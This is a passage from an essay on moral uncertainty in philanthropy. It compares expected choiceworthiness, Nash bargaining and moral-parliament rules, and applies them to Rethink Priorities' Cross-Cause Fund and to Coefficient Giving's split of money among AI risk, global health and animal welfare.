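In the main example, each worldview's favourite cause is worth 1 and its least favourite 0. This scale affects how much the worldviews' concerns count against each other, even though it looks neutral. If the donor doubled the animal view's numbers, animals would be worth 0.60, just behind AI risk at 0.62. If she multiplied them by ten, animals would get the whole budget. Nash bargaining would give the same budget as before in either case, because the change multiplies the product for every possible budget by the same amount. Under Nash bargaining, then, assigning higher stakes to a worldview would not by itself give it more influence.

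Supporters of expected choiceworthiness can limit the problem by putting all theories on a common scale, for instance by giving each theory's values the same variance across the options. In the main example, this doesn't change which cause wins. But a common scale can depend on options nobody would choose. Suppose the donor adds a project so cruel that it is worth −9 on the animal view, and again sets each view's best option at 1 and its worst at 0. The gap between helping animals and ignoring them shrinks from 1 to 0.1. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt reply that she can set the scale after leaving out any option that another beats on some theory and at least equals on the rest.

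Bargaining still requires a measure, within each theory, of how much better one option is than another, so it can't handle moral views that lack one. *There is no such thing as expected moral choice-worthiness (2023)* argues that expected choiceworthiness is undefined under very weak assumptions about what a moral theory is, and that every rule for moral uncertainty must sometimes give pathological results. If so, a donor can only choose the rule whose defects she minds least.

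### What happens without a deal

When two people negotiate, they usually have a fallback, which is what will happen if they fail to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that moral theories in one person's head have no obvious equivalent. They consider doing nothing, giving every theory its worst available result, and following a randomly chosen theory. In the main example, the first two fallbacks start every theory from zero, while the third gives the same expected values as separate spending. The choice of fallback determines whether health gets nothing or 40% of the money.

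Kaczmarek and colleagues defend separate spending by comparing it to a market, where people own their goods and trade only when it benefits them. This is a reasonable way to run a foundation whose departments have their own budgets. But the comparison assumes that each worldview is entitled to a share, so it gives someone who doubts that little reason to split the money.

The fallback can also reintroduce fanaticism. If failing to agree would be disastrous on a theory the donor thinks 99% likely, but only slightly bad on the other theory, the representative of the 1% theory can demand almost anything in return for agreeing. Separate spending prevents this in the main example, because each representative can refuse a bad deal and spend its own share.

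Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also object that Nash's rule ranks a 30/40/30 split no higher than a lottery that gives the whole budget to one of the three causes, with chances of 30%, 40% and 30%. Most people who want to split their money would not be happy with the lottery. If they prefer splitting because returns diminish, expected choiceworthiness can also support a split. In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness. The 2024 journal version, as quoted by Kaczmarek and colleagues, was more favourable. It found bargaining not obviously superior but added "neither is it clearly inferior".

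### One decision or many

A parliament's decision can also depend on how much of the budget the delegates consider at once. For example, a donor might have 50% credence in longtermism and 50% in the near-term human view, and give $100 this year and $100 next year. On the longtermist view, AI-risk work is worth half as much next year, because dangerous AI may be closer by then. On the near-term human view, health work is worth the same in both years and AI-risk work is worth nothing.

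If the representatives treat each year separately, they spend $50 on each cause in both years. That is worth 75 to the longtermist (50 + 25) and 100 to the near-term human representative. If they plan both years together, they can spend $90 on AI risk and $10 on health this year, then the full $100 on health next year. This raises the value to 90 for the longtermist and 110 for the near-term human representative.

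Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds. Planning a whole lifetime of choices at once would avoid it, but nobody can do that. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest that a person should consider together everything she can decide now. A donor can easily plan two years of giving, so she should, though it is less clear whether she should plan ten.

Voting on options in pairs can also go round in circles. Suppose three theories with equal credence rank the causes differently:

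- AI risk, health, animals
- Health, animals, AI risk
- Animals, AI risk, health

Two-thirds of the delegates prefer AI risk to health, two-thirds prefer health to animals, and two-thirds prefer animals to AI risk. Newberry and Ord consider this cycle a major defect, but one that is hard to avoid without accepting fanaticism. They cite the philosopher Nick Beckstead's result that any way of handling uncertainty must be reckless about tiny chances of enormous gains, too timid about risks worth taking, or inconsistent in this way.

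## Moral parliaments in actual giving

Rethink Priorities has tried these rules twice, first on imaginary charities and then with real donations. Coefficient Giving has divided a far larger budget among worldviews for about ten years, relying more on its staff's judgement than on a formula.

### How the tool scores a charity

In the Moral Parliament Tool, a free website by Rethink Priorities, the user chooses some worldviews, gives each a number of delegates and picks a rule for reaching a decision. Each worldview is a set of scores from 0 to 1 under five headings: which creatures matter, whether people count before they exist, whether preventing bad things matters more than creating good ones, what makes an outcome valuable, and how much risk is acceptable. The tool's Kantian worldview, for example, gives humans full weight and animals none, counts justice but not pleasure, and is strongly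 averse to risk. Its hedonist worldview counts only pleasure and pain, and weights each kind of animal by its capacity to feel them.

The tool describes 19 imaginary charitable projects in the same terms, including who benefits. If 90% of a project's benefits go to people and 10% to birds and mammals, the Kantian gives no credit for the last 10%. Each project also has a scale, which is the good it would do if it succeeded, as judged by someone who valued all its effects. The tool also includes the chances that the project does nothing, succeeds spectacularly or backfires. It uses all this to calculate each project's value under each worldview, and the delegates use those values to bargain or vote.

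The scales are rough. Researchers at Rethink Priorities chose them partly so that the worldviews would produce project rankings that seemed sensible, and they found it hard to agree on many of the numbers. The tool is therefore more useful for showing how the rules differ than for deciding which cause deserves the money.

### A parliament of effective altruists

To model the effective altruism movement, the researchers started from a 2019 survey in which 67% of respondents identified as utilitarians and another 12% as other kinds of consequentialist. They gave utilitarians two-thirds of the seats, and a quarter of those went to negative utilitarians, who want to reduce suffering but see no value in creating pleasure. The largest blocs count present and future people equally. Smaller groups count only people alive now, focus on the short term or dislike risk. The remaining third went to views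 further from utilitarianism, including a large group of egalitarians meant to represent people whose main concern is animals.

The delegates chose among three health and poverty projects, three animal projects and three projects against catastrophic risks, one of them on AI:

| Rule | Where the money goes |
|---|---|
| Most likely theory | Catastrophic-risk projects |
| Expected choiceworthiness | AI and shrimp |
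| Ranked-choice voting | Shrimp only |
| Approval voting | A broad mix, with little for standard health projects |
| Separate spending or Nash bargaining | The widest spread of projects |

Ranked-choice voting can't produce a mix because delegates vote on single projects instead of budgets. For the other rules, the researchers assumed diminishing returns, which encourages spreading the money. They found the same general pattern without that assumption.

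AI risk does well under the first two rules largely because so many delegates count future people in full, so these results are not evidence that it would win in a parliament of near-termists. The survey is also a weak guide to how many delegates each moral view should get, because respondents reported which view they identified with most, not how sure they were of it.

### Facts and values

The researchers concluded that, for worldviews popular among effective altruists, uncertainty about the facts matters at least as much as uncertainty about morality. One of their examples is the Cassandra Fund, an imaginary campaign that warns the public about existential threats to get safety laws passed. By default, its scale is more than 1,000 times that of a tuberculosis project and more than ten times that of a shrimp project. With equal seats for every worldview, it still does poorly under expected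 choiceworthiness, Nash bargaining and approval voting. If its scale is ten times larger, it does well under the first two rules, but still not under approval voting.

The chance of success matters just as much. If the campaign can't backfire and has a 10% chance of working, it ranks first under about half the worldviews even when its scale is fairly modest. A user can make even a charity for artists rank first under almost every worldview by raising its scale enough.

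A person-affecting delegate who counts only people alive now ignores any increase in scale that comes from a longer or happier future. He would still respond to evidence that the campaign saves more of them, so the price of a basis point matters to him.

Rethink Priorities later put more emphasis on values. In *Frequently asked questions*, a guide to its new fund, the organisation wrote that beliefs about animals' moral weight, risk and cluelessness are at least as important as cost-effectiveness. The two conclusions probably differ because the utilitarians in the earlier parliament already agreed about most moral questions and so disagreed mainly about facts, while the fund's worldviews disagree even about whether a shrimp has any moral weight.

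Rethink Priorities also considers animal work robust, because its effects are easier to observe than those of catastrophic-risk work and depend on fewer speculative steps. Its earlier study of risk aversion found cage-free campaigns cost-effective under nearly every reasonable attitude to risk. In the simulated parliament, work on shrimp gets money under rules as different as expected choiceworthiness and ranked-choice voting. But this robustness doesn't extend to doubts about the animals' moral weight, because invertebrates are so numerous that small changes in the weight assigned to them can move a lot of money within the animal budget.

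### The Cross-Cause Fund

Rethink Priorities launched its Cross-Cause Fund in May 2026 for donors who want to support the best projects in any cause. Funders usually divide their money among causes first and then look for good projects within each. Rethink Priorities thinks this is a mistake because projects within the same cause differ enormously in cost-effectiveness and risk. By its count, only 2% of the movement's research on priorities in 2025 compared projects across causes. It also doubts that anyone can keep all the relevant moral weights and probabilities in mind and apply them consistently, so it prefers a written model that critics can inspect.

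The fund passes donations on to eight others: two for global health, three for animals, and one each for AI, biosecurity and nuclear weapons. The model that divides the money works in four steps:

1. Researchers simulate the range of results that each fund might achieve.
2. Fourteen worldviews turn those results into scores, using their own moral weights, time horizons and attitudes to risk.
3. A parliamentary rule hands out an imaginary $200 million in slices of $2 million. After each slice, the score of the fund that received it falls, so the next slice may go elsewhere.
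4. The model repeats this with other rules and averages the budgets, giving more weight to the rules that the researchers trust more.

If the researchers trusted two rules equally, and one gave AI the whole budget while the other gave it 30%, AI would get 65%. The model used nine rules at launch, and Rethink Priorities has since reduced them to six.

Worldviews that count the far future give catastrophic-risk funds enormous positive or negative scores. Five of the fourteen worldviews, with 30% of the credence, ignore everything more than a century away, which limits the influence of those scores. But the model mostly assumes that humanity is in a time of perils, which Duffy acknowledged as a weakness. If Thorstad is right to doubt that assumption, the model overrates catastrophic-risk work for everyone who counts the far future.

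Commenters at launch said that 46% of the fund went to animals, two and a half times as much as to human welfare. That implies about 18% for human welfare and roughly 36% for catastrophic risks. One commenter said about a third went to AI risk, but that figure probably includes biosecurity and nuclear weapons, which would otherwise get almost nothing. Rethink Priorities is also less confident in how its model divides money among the catastrophic-risk funds, including AI's share, than in the rest of the allocation, because that division depends on how much of the total risk comes from each danger.

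The same commenter felt that animals shouldn't get so much more than people, and that AI risk was too uncertain to deserve twice as much as public health. Another thought 46% was too much for animals when AI might soon make existing charities irrelevant. Marcus Davis, who runs Rethink Priorities, replied that the model already cut the value of all non-AI work by 40% for this reason. He chose that figure after informally asking several people who work on AI or on comparing causes. Raising the cut to 90% would leave non-AI work with a sixth of the value it had under the 40% cut, but he said this barely changed the animal share and gave AI little more. Catastrophic risks as a whole got less money, probably because the cut also applied to biosecurity and nuclear work.

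This is to be expected if each worldview has its own share of the budget. A delegate who cares mainly about hens won't move her money to AI just because helping hens has become less effective, unless AI-risk work also helps hens. Even then, cautious delegates may refuse to fund work that is unlikely to succeed. The current model replaces the single cut with a separate multiplier for each fund, which can be above 1 if AI is likely to make the fund's work more effective.

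Nick Laing, another commenter, worried about the research team behind the model because he thought half of its members had been strong advocates for animals and none had a special interest in global health. Davis answered that Laing had listed the wrong people, and that the project's leader had begun her career in global health research. He added that some people in each cause thought his organisation favoured the others, and asked critics to point to particular numbers they disagreed with. That is a fair request, but a model with hundreds of judgement calls can lean one way without any single number being clearly wrong. Rethink Priorities also discloses financial ties. Organisations that have given it grants run six of the eight funds, and it has done commissioned research for GiveWell, which runs a seventh.

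Vasco Grilo did object to particular numbers. The Donor Compass, a quiz that lets people run the model with their own values, offered no option between giving animals no weight and counting a shrimp at 0.1% of a human. Someone who goes by neuron counts would count a shrimp at about a millionth of a human. Davis said such users should try the advanced version. Grilo also pointed out that Duffy had reduced only one of her two estimates of hens helped per dollar to allow for diminishing returns. Reducing both would make cage-free campaigns look worse.

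The first payout, described in Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund our first distribution round*, came to just over $700,000. The fund divided it according to a plan for $200 million, nearly 300 times as much. Rethink Priorities justifies this by treating its donors as part of one very large donor. But $700,000 is so small that giving it all to one cause would hardly run into diminishing returns, so most of the case for splitting it has to come from moral uncertainty.

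### Separate budgets at Coefficient Giving

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and then led Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), explained Open Philanthropy's approach in a 2016 essay on "worldview diversification". He proposed putting substantial resources behind every worldview that seemed highly plausible, partly because each extra dollar spent on a single worldview tends to do less good than the one before. He also imagined the worldviews as people who agree to share the money before they know which of them will have the most at stake.

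In 2018 he distinguished a long-termist view from two near-termist ones, one focused on humans and one that included animals. He expected to recommend that at least half of the money go to long-termist work and about a tenth to straightforward charity, such as GiveWell's recommendations. Unlike the Cross-Cause Fund, Open Philanthropy had no formula that turned credences into percentages.

The recent split looks quite different. For 2026, Coefficient Giving set aside $1 billion for catastrophic risks and another $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations. The GiveWell money alone exceeds all of Coefficient Giving's grants in 2024, which the encyclopedia entry *Coefficient Giving* puts at over $650 million. Animals get much less, probably under the $300 million a year that all donors together spend on them.

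Ariel Simnegar argued on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2023 that Open Philanthropy should give most of its near-term money to animal welfare. If animal grants do many times as much good per dollar as health grants, a near-termist who wants to do the most good should move money to them until the gap closes. Emily Oehlsen replied that the gap was less than tenfold, which weakens this argument but doesn't answer it. If animal grants did five times as much good per dollar and returns were logarithmic, animal funding would have to grow from $0.3 billion to $1.5 billion a year before the next dollar did as much good in health.

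Animal charities couldn't spend that much well at once, if the estimate that they have room for $120 million more in 2026 is right. The multiple could also be wrong by more than a factor of five. A better defence of the health budget is that it belongs to a worldview on which animals count for very little. That worldview would keep its share of the money however cheaply charities could help hens. Someone who rejects that worldview, and is only unsure how much hens can suffer, doesn't have this reason to protect the health budget.

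### Alexander's claim against the budgets

Alexander thought that marginal thinking and moral parliaments would bring a donor close to a sensible spread of giving without much help from longtermism. These are the budgets he would have to explain:

| Budget | AI risk | Health | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-Cause Fund, at launch | Part of the 36% for catastrophic risks | About 18% | 46% |
| Coefficient Giving, 2026 | At least $530 million, from the $1 billion for catastrophic risks | At least $1 billion | Probably under $300 million |
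| All donors, recent yearly totals | $1.4 billion to $1.9 billion | About $1 billion through GiveWell | $260 million to $300 million |

AI risk gets the largest share only when all donors are counted together, and no moral parliament chose that total. Many of the donors contributing to it are longtermists who fund AI safety to protect future generations. The Cross-Cause Fund gives the largest share to animals. Coefficient Giving gives the most to health in 2026, although AI may have received the most in 2025, when the funder gave AI safety nearly as much as GiveWell granted from all its donors.

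The first two budgets are also different in kind, since Coefficient Giving's figures are a year's spending, while the Cross-Cause Fund's are recommendations for adding to what others already give. Because animals get so little now, they could deserve 46% of the next $200 million, or $92 million, without deserving 46% of all giving. That $92 million is also less than the $120 million that animal funds could reportedly use.

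These budgets support Alexander's argument if he meant only that people who disagree about the future can support a mix of causes that includes AI. They don't support the stronger claim that his two ideas would lead a near-termist to give mostly as a longtermist would. A longtermist who expects an enormous future would put nearly all their money into reducing catastrophic risks, but that work gets about 36% of the Cross-Cause Fund and less than half of Coefficient Giving's money. Even those shares depend partly on worldviews that give weight to the far future.

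A parliament with no longtermists would probably give AI less. Without the longtermist in the earlier example, the near-term human view would have 57% of the credence and the animal view 43%. If each view spent its own share, and AI-risk work did 0.8 times as much good for living people as health work, health would get 57%, animals 43% and AI nothing. If AI-risk work did 1.2 times as much good, AI would get the 57% at first. But with logarithmic returns, that advantage would disappear once AI funding had grown by a fifth, or about $320 million a year, from its 2026 level. After that, the near-term human view would divide its money between AI and health, while a longtermist would keep funding AI.

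A near-termist who uses Alexander's two ideas therefore gives heavily to AI only as long as AI-risk work saves people alive today at a lower cost than health charities do. To justify giving heavily beyond that point, she needs the common-sense principle he kept in reserve, that human extinction would be extra bad. Accepting it would give a longtermist delegate, or at least a moderate one, a seat in her moral parliament.
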